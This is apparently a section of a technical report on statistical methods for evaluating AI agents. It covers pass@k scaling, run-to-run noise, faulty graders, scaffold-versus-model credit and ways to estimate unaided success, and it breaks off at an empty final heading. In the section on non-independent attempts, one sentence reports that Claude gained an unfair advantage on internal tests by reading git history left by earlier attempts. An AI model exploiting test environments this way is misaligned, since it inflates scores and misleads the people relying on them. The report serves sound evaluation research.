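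If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of having no success yet falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The average of this probability over many tasks often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same factor.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. The agent soon solves the easy tasks, so those that remain increasingly have a very small p. If the number of tasks with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) for small p, the average failure rate after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b) for large k. The power law comes from the mix of tasks and requires no change in how the agent behaves on any of them.

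For success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. By contrast, on a single task with p = 50%, the chance of 99 failures in a row is less than one in 10^29. In the widely spread benchmark above, b is 0.25, so ten times as many attempts divide the failure rate by only about 1.8.

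If few tasks in the mix have tiny success probabilities, or if some tasks are impossible, the average won't follow a power law for long, so it is risky to extrapolate from a few attempts to many. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, got better predictions by fitting a distribution of success probabilities and making more of the attempts on the harder tasks.

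No method can fully compensate for missing data. Milletarì and Kundu mention work by Dewasurendra (2026) on the limits of predicting pass@k beyond the number of attempts made. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen3.8-27B failed all 20 attempts on 10.65% of the tasks. If these tasks are impossible for it, 1,000 attempts would solve none of them, but if its success probability on each is 1%, 1,000 attempts would solve nearly all of them. The 20 failures don't rule out the second case, because 20 attempts at such a task would all fail 82% of the time.

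### How much a score changes from one run to the next

Testers often run an agent once on each task and report the share it solved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much these scores vary by chance. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

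Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely output, didn't remove the variation. Rounding in parallel computation and the way servers group requests can still change which output ranks as most likely. In one pair of runs with Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. The model then phrased its plan slightly differently, which led it to search one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. It put the new code in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but succeeded in the second.

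Uneven success rates across tasks make scores more stable from run to run. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves the others gets the same score every time. The variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen task is the sum of the variance between tasks and the variance within them, and only the variance within tasks changes the score when the same tasks are run again.

The model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on average with the simpler scaffold. If its success probability had been the same on all 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score would have been 2.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.1, so variation within tasks made up only about a quarter of the total variance. The same calculation gives about half for DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold. These shares are rough because standard deviations from ten runs are imprecise, but DeepSWE-preview's results over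 repeated attempts also indicate that its success probability differed between tasks. It averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally difficult, its pass@5 would have been 87.9% and its pass^5 0.5%.

Small improvements are hard to detect with this much noise. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that testers need about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% probability, and 36 runs to detect a one-point improvement. A gain of two or three points between single runs may therefore be due to chance.

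More runs can't make up for a small number of tasks, as the earlier simulation with 20 tasks showed. For M tasks sampled at random from a wider population, with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(variance between tasks)/M + (average variance within tasks)/(N × M).

Raising N shrinks only the second term, so testers who want to learn how an agent does on a kind of work should usually add tasks. They need repeated attempts to measure pass@k or pass^k, or to split the difficulty of each task.

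### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that one attempt's result does not affect another's. This assumption may seem implausible when an agent keeps making the same mistake. In *Bank-World*, all 32 attempts by four models at one task failed the same check on how much money was available to pay suppliers. In an attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent read the amount already drawn from a loan but left it out of the calculation. In 15 failed attempts at another task, two models made the same incorrect payments, apparently because both left a $275 claim out of the total.

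Repeated mistakes can be consistent with the formulas. An agent with a firm misconception about a task has a success probability p near zero on it, so its attempts can be independent and still fail every time. The mistake is applying an average p to that task. Gemini 4 Argon completed 38.5% of its attempts at the 25 tasks that don't involve a conversation. If it had the same chance on every task, it would be expected to fail all eight attempts on an average of about 0.5 tasks, but it did so on six.

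Misconceptions matter more when testers pool attempts by different models. Four models that each fail half of the tasks would all fail only one task in 16 if their failures were unrelated, but more if they share misconceptions. Switching models can still help when the models don't share a misconception. On the task with the incorrect payments, Gemini got the allocation wrong in all eight attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got it right in all of theirs.

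Attempts are not independent when they share an environment that changes. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking at the git history, a record of changes to the code, from previous attempts. Later attempts then don't start fresh, so ten of them are closer to one long attempt than to ten separate ones. Li and colleagues avoid this by restoring the initial database and opening a separate tool session for every attempt.

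A shared environment can also make attempts fail together. Suppose that a server problem makes the invented task impossible on 10% of days, and that the agent succeeds 22.2% of the time on other days. Its average success rate is still 20%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is still 89.3% if each attempt is on a different day, but it falls to 82.7% if all ten are on the same day. More attempts on that day could not raise it above 90%. Testers can check for this by spreading attempts over time and comparing results within and between batches.

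### What a faulty grader does over many attempts

Even a small rate of false passes, in which the grader accepts a wrong result, becomes serious over many attempts. Suppose an agent solves a task correctly in 1% of attempts, and the grader also accepts a wrong result in another 2%. Each attempt then passes with probability 3%, and over 100 attempts the reported pass@100 is

1 − 0.97^100 = 95.2%.

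The 100 attempts have only a 63.4% chance of including at least one correct result. A user who stops at the first accepted result will do worse, because two out of three accepted results are wrong. This user gets a correct result 31.7% of the time, a wrong one 63.5% of the time and none 4.8% of the time. More attempts would push only the last figure toward zero, and the first accepted result would still be right only a third of the time.

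False passes also distort the split. Suppose the reference never solves this task but gets the same 2% of false passes. In single attempts, the agent appears to contribute log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. With 100 attempts each, the reference passes 86.7% of the time and the agent 95.2%, so the apparent contribution falls to 0.13 bits, even though only the agent can solve the task. The reference's 2% in the running example could also be all false passes, so someone should read those four passing attempts before using them to calculate the difficulty.

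False rejections can have the opposite effect. If the grader rejects half of all correct results at random, the tested agent's success rate falls from 20% to 10%. Its pass@10 falls from 89.3% to 65.1%, but its pass@100 is still nearly 100%. More attempts don't help when the grader always rejects the same correct answer. Anthropic describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". It also says that if a leading model never succeeds in many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

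Testers can look for false passes by deliberately giving the grader wrong results. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 105 software repair tasks. Each grader had to reject the original faulty program, accept a known correct repair, and reject plausible but incomplete repairs. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the selected date, while typing an invalid date should keep the previous one. The grader had to reject a repair that removed the date in both cases.

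Testing with a few wrong repairs can reveal specific weaknesses but can't show that false passes are rare enough for large k. Even if only one wrong result in 1,000 passes, 100 wrong attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one false pass. By the 3/n rule, testers would need to see about 3,000 typical wrong results all rejected to show that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

Real graders may well have error rates of a percent or more. On the *Bank-World* tasks without a conversation, two language models used as judges disagreed about whether an attempt was a full success 2.2% of the time. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 1.1%, and it is higher if both are sometimes wrong on the same attempt.

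### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to success more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

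In a hypothetical benchmark, for example, the base model has a 10% chance of solving each task. Training raises that chance to 60% on half of the tasks and lowers it to zero on the other half.

| Attempts each | Base model | Trained model | Contribution of training in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | +1.58 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 50.0% | −0.38 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | −1.00 |

The base model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts. As with Sol and Grok, such a crossing means that the trained model got worse on some tasks. If the curves only converge, we can conclude much less, because nearly any improvement on tasks that the base model can sometimes solve should make them converge at large k. They also converge in the running example, although the tested agent is ten times as likely to succeed in each attempt.

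One reply to Yue and colleagues is that some passes are false. On a mathematics problem with a short numerical answer, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a grader that checks only the number will accept it. Over hundreds of attempts, these lucky answers add up, as described above. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that trained models had an advantage at large k as well. Their result depends on a language model's judgement of the reasoning, which can also be wrong.

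Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They report that the trained model could solve some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it got. This would be new ability in the sense used here, but it doesn't show that ordinary, shorter training has the same effect.

Evidence published in 2026 on agent tasks supports part of the original claim. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, on the 507 business tasks used by Li and colleagues. Training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The overall rate rose from about 52% to 61%, a contribution of 0.23 bits. The difference was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 attempts and had almost disappeared at k = 20.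 The trained model was also more likely to succeed on all of its attempts at a task.

This convergence is more informative than the one in the running example because the base model had failed all 20 attempts on about a tenth of the tasks, which left room for improvement. If training had doubled the base model's small success probabilities, the trained model's pass@20 would have been about as high as the base model's pass@40. The result suggests that training did little, on average, for the hardest tasks. It doesn't show the crossing that Yue and colleagues reported, and it comes from one model and one benchmark.

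The averages also combine gains and losses on individual tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Both versions failed every attempt on 35 tasks. The matching averages suggest that the two papers describe the same runs of the base model. If so, the base model failed every attempt on about 54 tasks, and the trained model solved about 19 of those at least once. The number of tasks never solved was nearly the same for both versions, so the trained model probably failed every attempt on a similar number of tasks that the base model had solved at least once.

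Those 19 tasks may not be new abilities. A model that fails a task 20 times could still have a success probability of up to 14%, so the base model might have solved many of them with a few more attempts. The dispute also depends partly on what counts as an ability. A base model with a 1% chance on a task is nearly certain to solve it for someone who can run 1,000 attempts and check the results automatically, but a customer who gets one attempt would hardly say that the model can do the task. Milletarì and Kundu add that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and sets no upper limit on what further training could achieve.

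The evidence so far suggests that much of this training makes existing solutions more reliable, though longer training may sometimes add new ones. A better test would focus on tasks the base model seems unable to solve. Showing that its success probability on one of these tasks is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes, and any apparent success would have to be checked by hand.

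## Dividing credit among model, scaffold and attempts

The tested agent on the invented task has a newer model and a newer scaffold than the reference, so testers can't tell from its contribution of 3.32 bits which of the two made the difference. If a team lets the agent try ten times and reports a success rate of 89.3%, part of that rate is due to the extra attempts. To separate the effects of model, scaffold and attempts, testers need results for combinations that perhaps nobody plans to use, such as the old model with the new scaffold.

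### What a scaffold can add

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, explains that the scaffold controls what the model sees, what happens when it acts, and when the attempt ends. The scaffold can therefore raise the success rate by showing the model more useful information, letting its replies do more, or not ending the attempt too early.

On the login task from Anthropic's guide, a model without tools can only suggest changes to code that someone has pasted into the prompt. With tools for searching files and running the program, it can find the flawed line and test its change. Memory matters more on long tasks because a model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. *MedicalHarness* includes questions about patient histories of 70 to 100 dialogue sessions, which don't fit into one window. On these questions, the model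 Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 0.77 with the scaffold Codex and 0.49 with ZeroClaw.

Planning tools and checks can keep a model from leaving work unfinished, but a check helps only if it looks for the right thing. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) describes two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on a task about collecting documents from participants. One participant had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. With the scaffold Goose, the model kept both documents. With Hermes, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. Its later check of the files it had selected found nothing wrong because the declaration wasn't among them.

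Scaffolds can also lower success rates. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the model that directed the others. The scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so anyone who saw only the answers would have blamed the models.

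### Retries inside a single attempt

Suppose a scaffold runs the reference agent from scratch up to 11 times, checks each result, and submits the first one that passes. If the check is always right, the success rate is

1 − 0.98^11 = 19.9%.

The testers see one submission and record one attempt. The results would be nearly the same as the tested agent's, so hidden retries alone could produce the whole 3.32 bits. The k in pass@k is then also misleading, because ten reported attempts could contain up to 110 tries.

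Some scaffolds instead run the model several times and submit the most common answer. This doesn't require a way to check answers, but it only helps if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. On a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to 32%.

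In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed how much simple retries could achieve with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They re-evaluated three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on the HumanEval programming problems. These agents run the model's code and, if it fails a problem's example tests, debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on its mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues compared published coding agents, including Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with three much simpler strategies on HumanEval. The first called the same model up to five times until its code passed the example tests. The second, "warming", also made the model's output more random with each try. The third, "escalation", started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the published agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over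 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with these three strategies on HumanEval. Developers may therefore have credited planning and reflection with gains that plain retries could have produced.

HumanEval suits retries unusually well because its problems are short and the scaffold can stop once the example tests pass. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder tasks, such as SWE-bench's. They also noted that OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection even at the same computing cost.

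Later results on harder tasks show large differences between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software work, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. For GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, the figures were 46% and 12%. A more expensive scaffold isn't always better. In *Harness-Bench*, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the scaffold Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

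Neither comparison includes a plain retry baseline with the same budget, so they can't show how much of a good scaffold's advantage retries would reproduce. On the invented task, the reference needs about 11 attempts to match the tested agent's 20% chance of success on one. If an attempt by the tested agent costs more than 11 times as much as one by the reference, retrying the reference is the cheaper way to reach 20%, provided a reliable check can identify a successful attempt.

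### Running every model with every scaffold

In a crossed design, testers run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. For the invented task, this adds two combinations to the two the report has used so far.

| Invented rates (200 attempts each) | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Effect of the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 4% | 2 points, or 1.00 bit |
| New model | 10% | 20% | 10 points, or 1.00 bit |

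Model and scaffold interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Whether they do depends on the unit, so a claim that they "don't interact" is incomplete without one. The new scaffold adds 2 percentage points to the old model's success rate and 10 to the new model's, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is none in bits, because the new scaffold doubles both models' success rates, which adds 1 bit to each, and the new model adds 2.32 bits with either scaffold.

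The choice of unit can even reverse the sign of an interaction. Given the other three rates, the new pair would succeed in 12% of attempts if there were no interaction in points, 18.5% if there were none in log odds, and 20% if there were none in bits. If the new pair actually succeeded in 15% of attempts, the model and scaffold would appear to help each other in points but hinder each other in log odds and bits.

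The HAL figures are a real example of the opposite pattern. SWE-Agent's advantage over the general-purpose scaffold was 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so model and scaffold do not interact when the advantage is measured in points. They do interact in bits, where the advantage was 1.00 for Claude, whose success rate doubled, and 1.94 for GPT-5, whose rate nearly quadrupled.

Changing the unit can't remove an interaction in which a scaffold helps one model and harms another, because all the units in this report rise with the success rate. Such a reversal is stronger evidence that the pairing matters than a difference in the size of two gains is. The small τ-bench trial from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* has possible examples. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another, and came last of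 the three under a third. With only 15 tasks, chance could easily produce such changes.

Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate combines the errors of all four success rates. With 200 attempts for each invented combination, the estimated interaction is 0 bits, with a 95% interval of about −1.9 to +1.9. The data are therefore compatible with the new scaffold multiplying the new model's success rate by a factor more than three times the old model's factor. In percentage points, the estimate is 8, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 15.7. A crossed design of this size can show that the new model is better than the old one, but it provides little evidence about whether the new scaffold helps one model more than the other.

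### Adding the abilities of model and scaffold

Testers can't run every new model with every scaffold. If the abilities of the two simply add up, they don't have to, because they can predict a new combination from results for its parts. Ge and colleagues tested this idea in *Agent Psychometrics*, which appeared in April 2026. They extended the Rasch model by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

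p = logistic function of (θ_model + θ_scaffold − β).

This assumes that the model and scaffold don't interact in log odds. Based on the first three invented rates, it would predict a success rate of 18.5% for the new model with the new scaffold. The invented true rate is 20%, but testers would need nearly 3,000 attempts with that pair alone to reliably distinguish 20% from 18.5%.

Ge and colleagues used public results from four programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GSO (speeding up existing software). Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so the split between model and scaffold let them place all four benchmarks on one scale. The joint analysis covered 74 models and 72 scaffolds.

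In the main test, Ge and colleagues left out some combinations of model and scaffold, although each model and each scaffold still appeared elsewhere in the data. They fitted the abilities to the remaining agents and predicted which tasks the missing agents would solve. They could do this on only two benchmarks, because SWE-bench Pro and GSO use one scaffold for all models. The table gives the AUC of these predictions.

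| Prediction for unseen combinations | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Upper bound, fitted with the missing results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive model closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound on SWE-bench Verified, and almost 90% on Terminal-Bench. Before a new agent had attempted any task, the sum of its model's and scaffold's abilities was as good an estimate of its overall ability as results from about ten randomly chosen tasks. But the baseline ignores which agent is attempting the task, so the improvement over it reflects both model and scaffold abilities. A version with model abilities alone would have shown how much the scaffold abilities improve the predictions.

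The evidence for adding model and scaffold ability is weaker. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with either the larger or the smaller of the two abilities, the AUC for randomly missing results on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. Under the sum, a better scaffold helps every model, while under the maximum it makes no difference to a model whose ability is still higher than the scaffold's. The data hardly distinguish between these rules, perhaps because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

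A more direct test compares the additive model with one that gives every model-scaffold pair its own ability, and so allows any interaction in a pair's overall ability. The AUC differed by at most 0.001 on the two benchmarks with several scaffolds. This is limited evidence for additivity because 46 of the 72 scaffolds occur only once in the joint data. When a scaffold occurs with only one model, its estimated ability is whatever fits that pair best, so it absorbs any interaction. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the additive model may lose so little because there are few scaffolds per model, about three on Terminal-Bench.

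They also caution that adding separate model and scaffold effects may fail as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds. So far, the evidence that models do better with their own developer's scaffold is mixed. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with at least four other scaffolds than with Anthropic's own Claude Code. On the general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, all three GPT-5.6 models scored about two points higher with Claude Code than with OpenAI's own Codex. On the 26 tasks that involve images or other non-text material, all three did better with Codex.

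### How much depends on the scaffold

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues), another paper from April 2026, concluded that scaffolds hardly matter. The researchers ran three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, in more than 25,000 runs. The tasks ranged from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Each model also answered separate questions that measured its knowledge and reasoning in each domain. In a statistical model of task success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

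The two scaffolds were very similar, however. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, while the other used a structured format for the calls. Both used the same tools and task descriptions, which came from the environment. The 1.5% therefore mostly measures the effect of the format and excludes much of what a scaffold can add. The models differed more, ranging from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

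Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents much stronger help by starting some runs with the first steps, or nearly all the steps, of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a well-defined procedure. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, results improved only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. This supports the view that scaffolds can't easily make up for weak reasoning, but it doesn't show that better tools or memory would be equally ineffective.

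The share of variance attributed to the model or the scaffold always depends on how much the compared models and scaffolds differ. In the invented crossed design, measured in bits, the model accounts for 84% of the variance and the scaffold for 16%. If the new model contributed only half a bit instead of 2.32, the same two scaffolds would account for 80% without being any better, because the models would be closer together.

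The share is larger when the scaffolds vary more. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models with five complete scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each. They split each average score into an overall mean, a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction between the two, and run-to-run variation. The scaffold effect and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and no scaffold was best for every model and kind of task. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered, so part of a good scaffold's contribution is getting the model to finish and submit an answer.

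*Harness-Bench* covers more models, testing ten with seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for every model except Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. Splitting the variance of the 70 published averages as in *MedicalHarness* attributes 51% to the model, 11% to the scaffold, and 38% to interaction and chance combined. Without Qwen, the share for interaction and chance drops to 17%. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. If a score varies by 1.5 points from run to run, which Bjarnason and colleagues found to be typical on SWE-bench Verified, chance alone would produce about ten of those 17 percentage points.

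Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves results. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared those pairings on other tasks with a single scaffold used for all models. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, changed by no more than 0.14 points. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points, a modest but useful gain given that only about a quarter of the attempts earned full credit. These results suggest that most interactions between current models and scaffolds are small, with occasional severe mismatches like that of Qwen and Goose.

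Even small interactions between model and scaffold matter when the differences between models are small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how far a ranking reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. On nine HAL benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A good match between model and scaffold is an advantage to someone choosing a complete agent, but it is a source of error for someone comparing models because its effect would change with another scaffold.

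Running more tasks doesn't remove this error. If V is the variance between models and W the variance of the interaction, the reliability of a model ranking with n scaffolds and unlimited tasks is

V/(V + W/n).

If V and W are equal, reliability is at most 0.50 with one scaffold and at most 0.80 with four. The HAL benchmarks had two or three scaffolds each. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. A team that wants to know which model is better should therefore spend part of its budget on more scaffolds.

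### A ledger for the 89.3%

One way to divide the 5.48-bit gain from the old agent's single attempt to the new agent's ten attempts is to make the changes in sequence and record the gain from each. The new model raises the success rate from 2% to 10% (2.32 bits), the new scaffold raises it to 20% (1.00 bit), and ten attempts raise it to 89.3% (2.16 bits).

If the team counts the attempts first, the attempts raise the success rate from 2% to 18.3%, a gain of 3.19 bits. The model and scaffold together then get only 2.29 bits, down from 3.32 before, because improvements counted later have less room to raise the success rate.

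The three changes can be made in six different orders. With ten attempts, the old model succeeds 33.5% of the time with the new scaffold, and the new model succeeds 65.1% of the time with the old scaffold. These are the last two rates needed to calculate how much each change adds in every order.

| Order of counting (invented task) | Model, bits | Scaffold, bits | Attempts, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
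| Model, scaffold, attempts | 2.32 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| Scaffold, model, attempts | 2.32 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| Model, attempts, scaffold | 2.32 | 0.45 | 2.70 |
| Scaffold, attempts, model | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.07 |
| Attempts, model, scaffold | 1.83 | 0.45 | 3.19 |
| Attempts, scaffold, model | 1.41 | 0.87 | 3.19 |
| Average of the six | 1.94 | 0.80 | 2.75 |

In common experiments, researchers choose an order without stating it. In an ablation, they remove each component separately from the finished system, which measures each one as if it had been added last. *MedicalHarness* ablates context management, planning and the way tools are presented. On the invented task, an ablation would credit the model with 1.41 bits, the scaffold with 0.45 and the attempts with 2.16, a total of 4.03. Adding each change by itself to the old system would give 2.32, 1.00 and 3.19, a total of 6.52. Neither total matches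 the 5.48 bits that the team has to explain.

The division of credit also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the new scaffold only gave the agent a hidden second try with a perfect check, the old model's success rate would rise from 2% to 3.96% and the new model's from 10% to 19%. These are almost the same rates as in the crossed design. The gain credited to the scaffold would then come from the extra attempt, and detecting this would require a record of what the scaffold did.

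### The Shapley average

The last row of the ledger shows the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each factor's value is its average gain over all possible orders. The values are 1.94 bits for the model, 0.80 for the scaffold and 2.75 for the attempts, which add up to 5.48 before rounding.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and a factor that never changes the result must get nothing. Two factors that have the same effect in every situation must get equal shares. When two ledgers are added together, each factor's share in the combined ledger must equal the sum of its shares in the two. These conditions are reasonable when there is no good argument for a particular order.

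Averaging over orders doesn't settle what counts as one factor. If the team treats the model and scaffold as a single factor, "the agent", there are only two orders to average over, and the agent gets 2.80 bits and the attempts 2.68. With three factors, the attempts had slightly more than the model and scaffold combined. The team can therefore change which side gets more credit by grouping the factors differently. The difference is small here, but it can be large when a system has many components that could be grouped or listed separately.

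The average would also mislead a customer considering one specific change from a known starting point, because it includes orders that don't apply to them. A customer who already lets the old agent try ten times would gain 2.29 bits by switching to the new agent. A customer who already has the new agent would gain 2.16 bits by allowing ten attempts instead of one.

Changing the unit can remove most of the disagreement between orders. Measured in independent reference attempts, the earlier unit based on −ln(1 − p), the 89.3% is worth about 110:

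110 ≈ 10 (attempts) × 5.2 (model) × 2.1 (scaffold).

The factor for attempts is exactly 10 in every order. The model's factor is between 5.2 and 5.5 and the scaffold's is between 2.0 and 2.1, depending on which of the two comes first. If the attempts are independent, this is the simplest split to report. If a team also publishes the number of attempts and the four single-attempt rates from the crossed design, readers can calculate the split in any other unit or order.

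## Pricing human help during an attempt

Human help can also raise an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent never finishes a task alone but does when an engineer steers it. Someone who wants to know whether the agent is dangerous, or nearly ready to work unsupervised, needs to know how likely it is to succeed without help. Two hundred failures without help show only that this probability is probably below 1.5%. A success with help shows that the agent can carry out the steps, but not how often it would find them on its own.

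In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate the probability that an agent completes a task unaided. One divides the task into subtasks and multiplies their success rates. The other lets an expert choose among the agent's possible next steps and measures the help from each choice in bits. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues described both methods as sampling estimates and tested them on tasks whose solve rates they could measure directly.

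### Multiplying milestones

A milestone is a subtask that marks partial progress. The milestone method assumes that every successful attempt completes the same milestones in the same order, so that

p1 = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Testers estimate each factor separately. To measure the second, they start the agent from a state in which the first milestone is already complete. That state can come from a human-written solution or from one of the agent's own attempts that reached the milestone.

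Suppose a task has three milestones and a hypothetical agent passes each with probability 10%, so p1 is 0.1%. In 100 full attempts, the testers would see no successes about 90% of the time. If they instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, they will see about ten successes at each, and the product of the three success rates will have a standard error of roughly half its value. It would take about 3,400 full attempts to reach that precision. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting the task never increases the variance if each milestone gets as many attempts as the whole task would.

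The method fails if the agent never passes one of the milestones, because the product is then zero.

### Charging an expert for each choice

Phuong and colleagues designed the second method, expert best-of-N, for such cases. Whenever the agent has to act, the testers sample N candidate next steps from the model and sort them by the probability the model gives them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first candidate that seems to make progress. The agent continues from there. Scaffolds can select among samples automatically, but here the judgement comes from a person, so the method charges for it. Picking the i-th candidate costs

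log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

The price comes from coding theory, where naming an option that has probability q takes −log₂(q) bits. The formula therefore treats the i-th candidate as having probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities sum to one because each is a difference of two neighbouring fractions:

1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1).

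The sum over the first n candidates telescopes to 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. Many other series also sum to 1, including one that halves the probability each time, but the sixteenth candidate would then take 16 bits, compared with 8.1 under this formula.

In an invented run, the expert makes five choices and picks candidates 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. Multiplying the factors gives

2 × 2 × 12 × 2 × 6 = 576.

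The help costs log₂(576) = 9.2 bits, and the estimate of the unaided success probability is 1/576, or 0.17%.

The estimate can be far too low when an agent hardly needs help. If the expert picks the first candidate ten times in a row, the estimate is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But an agent that takes a useful step 99% of the time would complete ten steps unaided about 90% of the time. Every choice counts as at least one bit of help, so each additional step at least halves the estimate, however easy the step is.

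Højmark and colleagues show that no conversion table can fix this. Suppose an easy task requires few bits and a hard task requires many. Adding a trivial step to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds one bit and hardly changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the two tasks require the same number of bits but have very different solve rates, so the number of bits can't determine the solve rate.

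### The test on ten tasks

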